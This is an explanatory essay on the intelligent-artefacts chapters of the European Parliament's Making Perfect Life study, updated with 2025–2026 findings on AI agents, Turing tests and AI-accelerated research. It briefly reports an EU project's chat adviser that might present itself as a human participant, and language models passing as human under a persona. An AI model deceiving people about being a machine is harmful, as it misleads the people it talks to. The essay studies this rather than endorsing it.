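# Intelligent Artefacts in the European Parliament's Making Perfect Life Study

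## What was Making Perfect Life, and how was its work on intelligent artefacts done?

Making Perfect Life was a study of bio-engineering that the European Parliament commissioned. It ran from 2009 to 2011, and its Final Report came out in 2012. The study covered attempts to engineer living things and attempts to build machines that behave like living things. It was a technology assessment, which means research that advises policymakers on the likely social, ethical and legal effects of a technology. The Parliament's body for this kind of scientific advice, Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), gave the work to four members of the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG), a consortium of research institutes. The Rathenau Instituut in The Hague coordinated the study. Its partners were the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna and two institutes in Karlsruhe, the Fraunhofer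 Institute for Systems and Innovation Research and the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), which belongs to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

Rinie van Est and Dirk Stemerding of the Rathenau Instituut led the project and edited its two main reports. They divided bio-engineering into four fields: the body, the brain, living artefacts (mostly synthetic biology, the design of organisms from engineered genetic material) and intelligent artefacts. The project used "intelligent artefact" to mean robots, software agents, avatars and smart environments that behave in lifelike ways. Four ITAS researchers, Knud Böhle, Christopher Coenen, Michael Decker and Michael Rader, wrote the chapter on intelligent artefacts in each report. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' sole responsibility and do not necessarily represent the Parliament's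 official position. The reports' recommendations are non-binding advice to members.

### Three phases and their reports

The preparatory phase lasted from September to November 2009. On 6 October 2009 the prospective partners met at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam to discuss and rank possible themes. This phase produced an interim study, *Making Perfect Life* (van Est, van Keulen and colleagues, 2010), which set out the four fields and the vocabulary that the later reports kept. All its authors worked at the Rathenau Instituut, and the ITAS team began writing only in the next phase.

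That phase ran from December 2009 to November 2010 and produced the Monitoring Report, *Making Perfect Life*, edited by van Est, Stemerding and van Keulen (2011). Its fifth chapter, "Engineering of Intelligent Artefacts", surveys the history of artificial intelligence, the state of robotics and software agents, European research funding, and the ethical and legal questions. Members of the Parliament and outside experts discussed the findings at a conference in Brussels on 10 November 2010.

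The Monitoring Report exists in two versions, one from 2010 (document number PE 446.046) and one from September 2011 (PE 471.570). This has caused some confusion in citations, even in the project's own Final Report, which lists the Monitoring Report under 2010 in one place and calls it a 2011 publication in another.

In the last phase, from December 2010 to September 2011, the teams focused on one development in each field that was close enough to practical use to raise questions for regulators. For intelligent artefacts they chose biocybernetic adaptation, a feedback loop in which a system senses the user's bodily or mental state and immediately changes its behaviour in response. The other cases were whole genome sequencing, devices that alter brain activity, and technical standards in synthetic biology. The teams presented a draft at a workshop at the Parliament on 11 October 2011. The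 Final Report, *Making Perfect Life* (van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, 2012), followed in December 2012.

The study has two chapters on intelligent artefacts. In the Monitoring chapter, the ITAS team surveyed developments across a very wide field and what might worry people about them. The team then used the case-study chapter to examine whether European law was adequate for one particular technique.

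### The money behind the subject

The Parliament had a direct interest in these machines because the European Union was already paying for research on them. The Monitoring Report, by van Est and colleagues, gives figures that the ITAS team obtained from the EU. Since 1998 the EU had spent more than €400 million on more than 120 projects in cognitive systems and robotics, an average of over €3 million each. Ninety were still running at the end of 2009. The Seventh Framework Programme, the EU's main research programme for 2007–2013, set aside about €9 billion for information and communication technology as a whole.

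The two figures cover different years, so one can't simply be divided by the other. The €400 million is also probably too low as a total for intelligent artefacts, because robots were also funded through other budget lines, including those for ageing, space and nanotechnology. Making Perfect Life warns that its definition of the field is too broad for exact accounting. It concludes that intelligent artefacts were an important part of the EU's spending on emerging technology and a small part of its spending on information technology, which seems right.

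The editors worried less about the size of the budget than about the lack of scrutiny that came with it. The Commission's research department had a directorate for science in society. The department for information technology, which paid for most of the work on neural engineering and intelligent machines, had no equivalent, only the standard ethical review of individual projects. The ITAS researchers were less critical, and thought the EU dealt with the ethical and legal side of intelligent artefacts to a significant degree, though not comprehensively.

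### Two slogans and a mix-up

The editors based the whole project on the idea of convergence, which holds that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) advance by contributing to one another. They saw influence running in both directions across the traditional division between the physical and biological sciences, and they took their names for the two directions from the economist W. Brian Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology* (2009).

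"Biology becoming technology" means treating living things as mechanisms that people can repair or redesign. Van Est and colleagues give the example of deep brain stimulation, in which doctors place electrodes in the brain to change its activity. "Technology becoming biology" means that technology takes on properties associated with living things, such as learning, self-repair or reproduction. One of their examples is a robot that displays emotions.

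At the start, the editors called these two phrases metaphors and slogans. They hoped to use them as "sensitising concepts", a term from sociology for ideas that suggest where to look without fixing what one will find. The phrases were meant to give the reader a pattern, because a survey of four large fields could easily turn into a list.

In the concluding chapter of the Monitoring Report, however, van Est and Stemerding sort technologies inconsistently between "biology becoming technology" and "technology becoming biology". Their table of research activities lists artificial intelligence under "technology becoming biology", together with affective computing (computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotions). It lists persuasive computing, the design of computers to change what people do or think, under "biology becoming technology". Two pages later, artificial intelligence instead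 "links to" biology becoming technology, and persuasive technology illustrates technology becoming biology.

The table almost certainly shows what the editors meant, and the labels were swapped in the text. The editors justify the placing in the text by saying that persuasive technology resembles a non-invasive form of "forward engineering of the brain", their name for tools that support or manipulate a working brain. But one page earlier they classed forward engineering of the brain under *biology becoming technology*, so by their own argument persuasive technology belongs there too, which is where the table and the executive summary put it.

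Even with the labels the right way round, some technologies are hard to assign to one trend. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the editors list persuasive technology both among new interventions in the human brain and among new lifelike artefacts, although they associate interventions with one trend and artefacts with the other. In the Final Report, van Est and colleagues dropped the table and the contradictory passage but kept the double listing. Animats, which are machines controlled by living animal neurons, cause the same difficulty, and the editors concede that the distinction between the two trends vanishes in this research.

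A program that reads a person's mood and tries to change it fits both phrases, because it is a machine with a lifelike ability and also a tool for working on a living being. The phrases are useful prompts for asking what a system has borrowed from living things and what it does to the person in front of it, but they fail as categories. This makes at least one of the editors' claims very hard to check for intelligent artefacts. They predicted that public debate would spread from "biology becoming technology" to "technology becoming biology", but a quarrel over one persuasive app could count as an example of either.

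Fortunately, the ITAS chapters rely little on the two slogans, and most of what Böhle and his co-authors claim about particular machines would hold without them. Two of the experts they consulted even objected to the project's central question, whether technology is becoming life.

### Eleven experts and a questionnaire

For the Monitoring chapter, the ITAS team read the research literature and put a set of open questions to experts. They ran no experiments. In the Monitoring Report, van Est and colleagues thank eleven of these experts by name and state that all had coordinated EU-funded projects in the field or acted as high-level experts at European level. Nine of the eleven worked in Italy, Germany or Austria. The questions covered how human-like a machine should be, whether computers could have emotions, who should be responsible for what a learning robot does, and what the experts thought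 of the field's more distant visions. The team published nine answers on human-like design and eight on emotion, shortened and without names.

People who have spent years building talking agents or walking robots know where these systems fail, and a panel of them gives a fair idea of the range of informed opinion around 2010. Their disagreements are especially informative. If researchers from one fairly small funding community could not agree on whether robots need a human shape, the Parliament had no settled expert view to rely on.

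The panel's answers cannot show how common any opinion was among researchers at large. For example, five of nine technical experts named health care and assisted living as the most relevant use for robots. Even if the nine had been drawn at random from the whole field, which they were not, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 21 to 86 per cent. Elsewhere, Making Perfect Life refers to "most" experts or "a majority" without giving a count, which in a group of eleven may mean six people.

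Selection is the more serious problem. These were largely people whose projects the EU had funded, so they were poorly placed to judge whether the field deserved its money or whether its promises were sound. Their doubts deserve more weight than their hopes, because researchers have little to gain by playing down their field's prospects. For an outside view of Europe's standing in robotics, Making Perfect Life used a 2006 assessment by an American panel for several US government agencies. The panel thought Europe strong in home and eldercare robots and warned that the United States was in danger of losing its lead in several areas. The assessment is independent of the EU, but such warnings are also a common way to seek US government funding.

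The study has two smaller weaknesses. First, the questionnaire and the literature overlap, because Rafael Capurro and Brigitte Krenn are among the eleven respondents and the chapter also draws on publications by both. Agreement between a respondent and a cited paper may therefore be one person's view counted twice. Second, the wording of the questions was not neutral. The question on emotion opened with the suggestion that researchers often go beyond treating machine feelings "as if" they were real, and it named Rosalind Picard, the pioneer of affective computing, as an example. One respondent replied that hardly anybody in the field held such a view, and another asked what was unclear about the field's ambitions. The answers therefore partly reflect reactions to the question's premise.

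### Six invitations to Karlsruhe

For the case-study chapter, the ITAS team again began with the literature, then held an expert workshop in Karlsruhe on 14 July 2011 and later sent experts a questionnaire. In an annex to the Final Report, van Est and colleagues list six people invited to the workshop: two researchers from Fraunhofer ISI, a computer scientist from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a philosopher from Kaiserslautern, a freelance game designer, and Martin Rost of the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein.

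Half of these guests came from a partner institute of the project or from the university to which ITAS belongs. None represented a maker of medical devices or cars, or an organisation of patients, carers or older people, although the researchers expected care to be among the first uses of the technology. But the group had less stake in the technology's success than the eleven experts of the year before, since it included people such as a data protection official and a philosopher, who had no prototype to defend.

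The choice of guests visibly shaped the analysis. The chapter divides the parties into organisations that process data and individuals who are subject to it, with unequal power, and credits this scheme to data protection authorities such as Rost's. Its material on how online gaming platforms monitor players came from the game designer, Michael Straeubig. Consulting guests like these is a sensible way to find out what might go wrong, but a weaker way to find out how likely that is or how much users would mind.

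The follow-up survey's forecasts have the same limits as those of the earlier questionnaire. Respondents expected the first applications in health care, the care of older people and gaming, and they disagreed about the importance of military uses. The most telling answer came from a respondent who was developing such systems and called surveillance an undesirable use for them, arguing that nobody should monitor a person's physiology without consent.

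## In what sense did the authors think machines were becoming lifelike and autonomous?

Böhle and his co-authors used "lifelike" in a fairly modest sense. In their Monitoring chapter for STOA, a machine is lifelike if it has some property, such as intelligence, that people used to associate with animals or humans. They warn that many terms in artificial intelligence are analogies borrowed from the study of people and animals. A robot that "learns", for example, need not learn the way a child does.

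### Three routes to a lifelike machine

The ITAS team describes three ways of making an artefact lifelike. Engineers can try to reproduce something that living things do, such as learning or adapting to a changed situation. They often borrow a guiding image from biology ("neural networks", "swarm intelligence"), but it can come from elsewhere, as when some developers think of a service robot as a "companion". Engineers can also design an interface that gives the machine body language or a show of moods. Finally, they can use sensors to pick up the user's pulse, facial expression or signs of stress, and have the machine adjust its behaviour in response.

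These routes make very different demands on a machine. Paro, a robot seal for therapeutic use with older people, appeals to people mostly because of how it looks and responds. The ITAS team puts it among products that are "not particularly sophisticated", even if some users find them intelligent. A delivery robot that learned its way around a hospital would be lifelike in a more demanding sense, but it might not appeal to anyone. "More lifelike" can therefore mean either more capable or merely more appealing.

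### Two winters and a body

The authors preferred situated AI, which ties intelligence to having a body and acting in a physical and social environment. They based this preference on the field's history, which includes two "AI winters", when confidence and funding collapsed.

Early researchers mostly tried to describe intelligence as operations on symbols. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer could beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, and the machines relied largely on calculating enormous numbers of moves. On most other problems the number of possibilities grew too fast for the computers of the time. Programs could prove theorems and solve geometry problems, but they struggled to recognise a face or cross a room. A rival approach, networks of artificial neurons, lost support after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised it as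 a dead end in 1969. The first AI winter lasted until about 1980.

Funding returned with expert systems, programs built from rules that engineers had gathered from human specialists. These systems were hard to keep up to date and made what the ITAS team calls "grotesque mistakes" on unusual problems. A second AI winter followed in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Situated AI offered a way around this failure. If nobody can write down everything a machine needs to know, the machine might instead build up its intelligence from the bottom, as an infant does, by moving about in the world. The approach suited the ITAS team's subject, since a robot in a kitchen will always meet things its makers did not foresee.

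But the team went too far in treating "modern AI" and "situated AI" as the same thing. One of its sources, the AI researcher Luc Steels, still defended symbol processing and wanted several approaches to coexist. The chapter also mentions that neural networks had been used commercially to read characters and recognise speech since the early 1990s, and those systems had no real bodies.

Neural networks turned out to matter most. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after a 2008–09 panel on AI's future, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman wrote that machine perception was finally starting to work. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman added that the advance "was not anticipated" and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The ITAS team was right that hand-written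 rules would not be enough, but the systems that later learned to converse learned from vast quantities of text, without a body.

### Leaving the cage

A typical industrial robot has one arm, stands in a fixed place, often inside a cage, and repeats a task that a specialist has programmed. A robot in a home can't work like this, because its surroundings change and its owner is not a roboticist. The ITAS team says that such a robot must be autonomous, by which it means that the robot must perceive its surroundings well enough to move through them, identify tasks that need doing, and have "a capacity for some decision making" so that it can do them well. A robot can be autonomous in this limited sense without having purposes of its own.

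The authors claim that programmers can achieve most of this from the top down, by specifying in advance what the robot should do. They give no source, but the robot vacuum cleaners they mention make the claim plausible.

A learning robot senses its environment, plans an action, tries it and keeps what worked, so it does not start from nothing each time. Trial and error is essential to this process, as it is for people. Even the programmer who wrote the learning procedure cannot specify in advance what the robot will have learned after six months in a home the programmer has never seen.

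The ITAS team took artificial neural networks as its main example. Each artificial neuron receives signals, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, and passes on a result that depends on the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights, and f is a fixed function. Training changes the weights until the network gives useful outputs. An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit statements ("if the patient has fallen, call a nurse"), which a person can read and correct. A network spreads the same competence over a large table of numbers, none of which refers to patients or nurses on its own.

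The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whom the authors follow here, wrote in 2004 that such weights "cannot be interpreted directly anymore". The ITAS team turned this into the stronger claim that a network "does not admit any possible interpretation of its internal processes". This does not follow, because a table of weights that is unreadable as it stands may still be studied indirectly, for example by observing which parts respond to which inputs. The weaker claim is enough for Matthias's argument about a responsibility gap.

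### Care robots, hospital swarms and software agents

The chapter's examples show that most machines of around 2010 were far from learning in this way. Care-O-bot III, from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, supported people as they walked and could grasp objects with three touch-sensitive fingers. The authors thought it blurred the line between an assistant and a carer. The EU project IWARD aimed to build a swarm of hospital robots, each able to act alone while staying in contact with the rest. Its possible tasks included finding a doctor, calling a nurse, cleaning the ward and directing visitors, and the robots were also meant to notice when a patient fell. The developers expected the swarm to do far more than any single robot could, but the chapter reports no trial results.

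The experts were more cautious. They named learning from live sensor data and social behaviour among the areas where the field still needed breakthroughs.

Software agents are programs that pursue a goal with some independence. The ITAS team distinguished them from avatars, which represent a human user in a game or virtual world, but expected the two to merge into "virtual Doppelgangers" that could talk and carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In the team's main source, a 2005 roadmap, the EU-funded network AgentLink judged that learning in systems of many agents was still at an early stage and would first be used in areas such as entertainment, where mistakes are not dangerous. The authors wrote that an agent that could reliably search for information was "still largely a vision".

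By 2026 agents had gone far beyond this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a common measure of their ability. METR estimates how long human experts need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this measure at about five hours of human software work for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast much too conservative.

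The exact numbers are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few very long tasks. METR published a broader set of tests in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Human time is an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

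Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast what agents can do in an office, but it gives much less support to the 2011 picture, in which reliable search was still a distant goal.

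The remaining weakness fits the ITAS team's account of autonomy rather well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models are now good at making decisions within a task that someone has set, but worse at identifying a task worth doing, at least in research, where success is hard to check.

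### Does a machine need a human shape?

The experts' nine answers on human-like design differed on whether it was needed. One respondent said it was needed and deserved support. Another called it essential to understanding how to design intelligent artefacts. A third saw no need for it, because people in that respondent's project switched effortlessly between treating a machine as a living thing and as a machine. A fourth thought most applications could do without it, though games were an exception, and wanted designers to keep the difference between human and machine as clear as possible.

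The other answers depended more on circumstances. One expert found human-like design necessary in some cases and mere marketing in others. Another accepted it for ease of use but feared serious ethical consequences if people confused a machine's capabilities with a human's. A third said it could be friendly or deceptive, depending on the situation. A fourth thought a machine should be able to do what its appearance suggests, and recalled callers' anger when a telephone system is presented as understanding them like a human operator and then fails. The last wanted researchers to build machines as human-like as possible so they could find out how little likeness people need.

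The authors write that "most" experts wanted a robot's shape to suit its task, but this is a bare majority at best. Four of the nine answers tie human-like design to the application or situation, and a fifth, about packaging, comes close. The chapter's practical arguments for a human shape are more useful. Stairs, cupboards and door handles are made for adult bodies, and a robot with a similar body can learn by imitating people. Some developers, however, avoided the human form because it leads users to expect too much.

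For software agents, the ITAS team reached a firmer conclusion of its own, that social performance matters more than shape and that language is the most important part of social performance. The team relied on Clifford Nass and Scott Brave, who held that people cannot suppress their natural responses to speech even when it comes from a machine, and on the sociologist Peter Fuchs, who argued that written language has a similar hold on us. It also pointed to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that people were drawn to talk to even though it used simple pattern matching. None of this evidence compares a talking machine without a body to a human-looking machine that can't talk, so the claim was more a good, well-informed bet than a finding.

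### Becoming life without becoming biology

The authors write that machines acquire lifelike features and then enter people's homes, workplaces and online lives, and that "it is precisely in this sense that technology is becoming life". They say that in most cases technology is not turning into biology, even in quite visionary scenarios.

The authors admit three qualifications. One is that animats physically combine biology with technology. In one line of research, networks of cultured rat neurons controlled a flight simulator, and the researcher Steve Potter called such hybrids "semi-living animals". Another is that designers copy the bodies and movements of animals so often that the authors speak of "a kind of techno-zoology". The last, that lifelike artefacts in daily life will blur some boundaries, is hardly a qualification, because it restates the main conclusion.

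Refrigerators and telephones are also part of daily life, but nobody thinks they are becoming alive. Intelligent artefacts differ because they made the authors worry about agency, meaning who or what is behind an action. They wrote that "human agency can become indistinguishable from machine agency", and thought this uncertainty had already begun in online shops, chats and games. One of their examples was CyberEmotions, an EU project that planned an artificial adviser to calm heated online discussions. The adviser might appear openly as a machine or present itself as "just another human participant".

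People who are unsure what a machine is may also be unsure how to treat it. The authors argue that as long as machines do not suffer and are not self-conscious, damaging or destroying one is not an ethical problem in itself. It becomes a problem if it violates the dignity of humans, or perhaps of animals, or leads to someone being treated unjustifiably. They conclude that any limits on how people use machines should depend on the consequences for humans and other living beings. They also raise, but do not answer, the AI researcher Blay Whitby's question of whether society should let people act out torture or sexual abuse on human-like robots in private.

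The authors hold this position "for the present moment at least", and their argument leaves room for change in two ways. First, it would no longer apply to a machine that could suffer or was self-conscious. Second, they consider Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never use a person merely as a means. In a utilitarian reading, protection depends on having interests and feelings rather than on being human, so it can cover animals and, the authors accept, could one day cover advanced machines. They do not say how anyone would find out that a machine suffers, and without some test the condition gives little guidance in a disputed case.

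### Machines that pass as people

One of the experts rejected the worry about confusion: "I cannot imagine a real risk of humans mistaking technology to be 'living'." To be socially competent, this expert argued, a machine would need vast knowledge of customs, cultural norms and the world, and would have to notice tiny deviations from what is normal. The expert therefore expected the realism of interaction to "remain highly limited for many years to come".

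Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a controlled test of whether people could tell a machine from a human in text conversation. Their 284 participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old who knew internet culture and wrote very short messages. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so judges found the model more convincing than the real people. They picked ELIZA 23 per cent of the time, which shows that they were not simply guessing.

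Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent. This is relevant to the ITAS team's work, which had quoted Brigitte Krenn and colleagues as saying that personality is "indispensable" for lifelike agents. However, the persona changed the model's spelling and slang as well as its character, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Judges most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their choice, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12 per cent of games.

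The effect also appears in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, and registered the prediction before running 36 games in May 2026. Their judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, and 3 remained undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language as a sign of humanity did worse than chance. The average score was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges might have had a modest ability to spot the machine that the study could not detect.

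In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more strictly and got the opposite result, with only one participant mistaking the machine for the human. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, and the related GPT-4o scored only 21 per cent without a persona in Jones and Bergen's study. The choice of model may explain as much of the difference as the stricter rules do. Speech is also harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

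The expert's forecast has therefore failed for short written conversations, and the reason behind it no longer holds, because models can now display enough social knowledge to pass. But fourteen years may count as "many years", and mistaking a chat partner for a human is different from believing that a robot in the room is alive. The ITAS team's own worry about agency has held up much better, as has its view that language matters more than shape, since the machine in these text experiments had no visible shape.

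### The panel that doubted an intelligence explosion

The authors called artificial intelligence "highly vulnerable to hype" and advised policymakers to focus on realistic developments. In support, they cited a panel convened in 2008–09 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all established researchers. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

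The ITAS team relayed this accurately, along with the panel's wish for more research on verifying how complex systems behave, but left out some panellists' recommendation that researchers define "intelligence explosion" better. The team's own experts were less united than the panel. Most regarded a post-human future as science fiction, but one expected fully autonomous machines that would be intellectually superior to humans.

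About five years later, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers no longer shared its confidence, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company that makes the Claude models. Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence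 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

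A doubling of research speed is not yet an explosion, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But the panel was sceptical about AI helping to build better AI, and by 2026 that effect was strong enough to measure. The panellists who asked for a better definition gave more useful advice, because without one it is hard to say how much acceleration would prove the sceptics wrong. Measuring research speed cannot settle the panel's separate doubt about loss of control.

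## What did they expect of machines that read and respond to emotion?

The ITAS team surveyed lifelike machines in general, then turned to computers that adjust to their user's state. In their chapter of the Rathenau Institute's Final Report, Böhle and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of computing by the signals each uses.

Affective computing uses signs that another person could notice, such as voice, facial expression and posture. For example, a program might infer from video of a student's face that the student is bored, so that an on-screen teacher can change the lesson. Physiological computing uses bodily processes that people barely control, such as pulse, the electrical activity of the skin and muscle tension. An electromyogram, which records muscle activity, can pick up changes in the eyebrow that a program uses to infer whether someone finds a picture pleasant or unpleasant.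 Neurophysiological computing uses signals from the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded through electrodes on the scalp, can indicate how alert a person is.

Some researchers hoped that brain signals would also reveal emotions that a person was hiding. The practical uses around 2011 were more modest, mainly helping disabled people control machines. But the authors saw that a games console might now take measurements that previously mostly doctors had taken, from patients who had reason to trust them.

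### From a blink to a larger font

The authors divide the feedback loop of biocybernetic adaptation into four steps: the system collects data, interprets them, makes a decision and acts.

Van Est and colleagues give a simple example in the Monitoring Report, from the researchers Jennifer Allanson and Stephen Fairclough. A sensor measures how long a computer user's blinks last. The program classifies long blinks as a sign of fatigue and increases the font size to help the tired reader. The sensor keeps measuring as the user reads on, and the loop repeats.

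Each step can fail separately. The sensor may miss a blink, or the user may be blinking slowly because the air is dry. Even if the program detects fatigue correctly, a break may help the user more than larger text.

Daimler's Attention Assist comes close to this loop. It builds a profile of the driver at the start of each journey and compares it with how the driver is steering. When it detects typical signs of drowsiness, it sounds a signal and a display advises a break. Making Perfect Life does not count the system as a true case because its interface does not adapt to the driver. The distinction is a fine one, since a new message also changes what the display shows, and it matters little for privacy. The study points out that such a system could easily keep a permanent record of how someone drives, and it could do that whether it responds with a beep or by rearranging the dashboard.

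### One signal, several states

The authors regarded interpreting bodily signals as a fundamental research problem. A signal can accompany several mental states, each of which can appear in several signals. Raised blood pressure, for instance, may mean that a player finds a game challenging or that the game is causing stress. A game that adjusts its difficulty has to distinguish the two, because only a player who enjoys the challenge wants it to continue.

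Combining several signals might help. But Maja Pantic and colleagues found, in a 2008 paper cited in the study, that most methods for analysing human behaviour relied on one kind of signal, ignored context and could not handle longer periods.

Even a good detector can be wrong in most of its detections if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the font-enlarging program runs in 1,000 sessions and the user is tired in 20 of them. The detector catches 90 per cent of tired users (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of alert users alone (its specificity).

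True alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18

False alarms: 0.10 × 980 = 98

Share of alarms that are right: 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16 per cent

The detector judges nine out of ten users correctly, but about five out of six of its alarms are false because alert users outnumber tired ones by 49 to 1. If half the users were tired, 90 per cent of the alarms would be right. A laboratory test with equal numbers of tired and alert people would therefore make the detector look far more useful than it would be in an ordinary office.

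A needlessly large font is only a nuisance. Making Perfect Life also considers surveillance systems that look for dangerous people in a crowd, and asks how far such a system should be allowed to act on its own diagnosis, for example by isolating someone. Dangerous people in a crowd are presumably much rarer than tired people at a desk, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false, and each false alarm would do more harm. Such a detector is also hard to test. Participants in the Karlsruhe workshop pointed out that a proper test would need data from people with real criminal intent, and that volunteers who pretend to have it are a poor substitute.

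### Partners, monitors and attentive rooms

Making Perfect Life groups the possible applications into three areas. In the first, the computer is a sensitive partner that often takes the place of a teacher, nurse, doctor or friend. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, were developing a toolkit to help autistic children understand other people's emotions. There were also games that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder played by producing a desired pattern of brain activity. Most practical use was still in clinical testing.

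The second area is monitoring people's performance, attention or fatigue to step in when something is wrong. One proposal was to wake air traffic controllers when their attention drifted too far. Another was to let cars drive closer together on crowded roads by taking the drivers' condition into account. One workshop participant, however, doubted that a system adapting to a pilot's current mood would be much use.

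The authors worried that people would lose skills if they relied on such a system to take over. They also described an expert whose working style is unusual but effective. If the system steps in too early, the expert may change that style to suit the system, and perhaps work less well than before. There was already some evidence that people adapt to machines in this way. Böhle and Pfadenhauer (2011), in *Intelligente Artefakte als Herausforderung für Soziologie und TA*, summarise Antonia Krummheuer's study of people talking to Max, a conversational agent at Bielefeld University. The conversations often succeeded only because users worked out how the program was structured and adjusted to it.

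Ambient intelligence, the third area, means surroundings with embedded sensors and computers that recognise people and adapt to them. A fully developed system would be unobtrusive, respond to what people do and predict what they want. In an older person's home, for example, a sensor might detect a fall and alert a carer.

A well-known paper for the European Commission's advisers had set 2010 as the date for ambient intelligence to spread, but that year had passed. The ITAS team expected separate "islands of ambient intelligence" to join up gradually, and put the general version at least 10 to 15 years away, or 2022 to 2027 at the earliest, counting from 2012. This forecast has held up so far, since homes in 2026 may contain many clever devices but general ambient intelligence is not part of ordinary life. The forecast was also fairly safe, because "at least" meant that only an early success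 could refute it. The prediction about islands was bolder and more useful. The products that Rogge (2023) lists in *Defining, Designing and Distinguishing Artificial Companions*, a review of two decades of research, are mostly individual robots and apps, roughly as one would expect if the islands came first.

### Recognising, showing and having emotions

When researchers call a robot "sad", they usually mean that it behaves as if it were sad. In the Monitoring Report by van Est and colleagues, the ITAS team's question to its experts about emotion centred on this "as if". The team concluded from the answers that recognising users' emotions was without doubt the main line of research. Whether machines should also express emotion was an open question, and most experts rejected the idea that machines could or should have emotions.

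The experts' individual answers varied. One said a machine could hold a convincing conversation without feeling anything, just as chess programs that simply played well had been much more successful than those that tried to play as humans do. Another suspected that recognising emotions might depend on having them, because people recognise an emotion from having felt it themselves. A third thought a research robot could have emotions "at least structurally" if its sensors fed a mechanism that evaluated what was good for its survival, but had trouble imagining a machine that really felt something.

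Making Perfect Life found especially strong the argument that machines cannot have emotions because emotions are rooted in bodily processes that machines cannot replicate. The argument is weaker than the study suggests. One of the experts who made it also said that the answer depends on which theory of emotion one accepts. A computer has no direct equivalent of a bodily feeling, such as a flutter in the stomach, but the research robot might qualify if an emotion is a state that evaluates events and guides action. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the team's preference for situated AI, which gives the machine a body because bodies matter.

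The question may not matter for the effect on society, which, as the expert with the research robot remarked, depends on whether the simulation is natural and convincing. Böhle and Pfadenhauer summarise the argument of the philosopher Mathias Gutmann, who still wanted to keep the "as if" when describing such machines. He recommended looking beyond the relationship between user and machine to the manufacturer's purposes, so that people still see the machine as a means to somebody's end.

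### Reading faces and changing minds

The authors' worries about privacy and manipulation center on those purposes. A system that adapts to its user can build a profile of how that person handles stress, when their performance drops and what their weaknesses are. Employers could use such profiles in hiring and firing. The data might even point to an illness the person does not know about.

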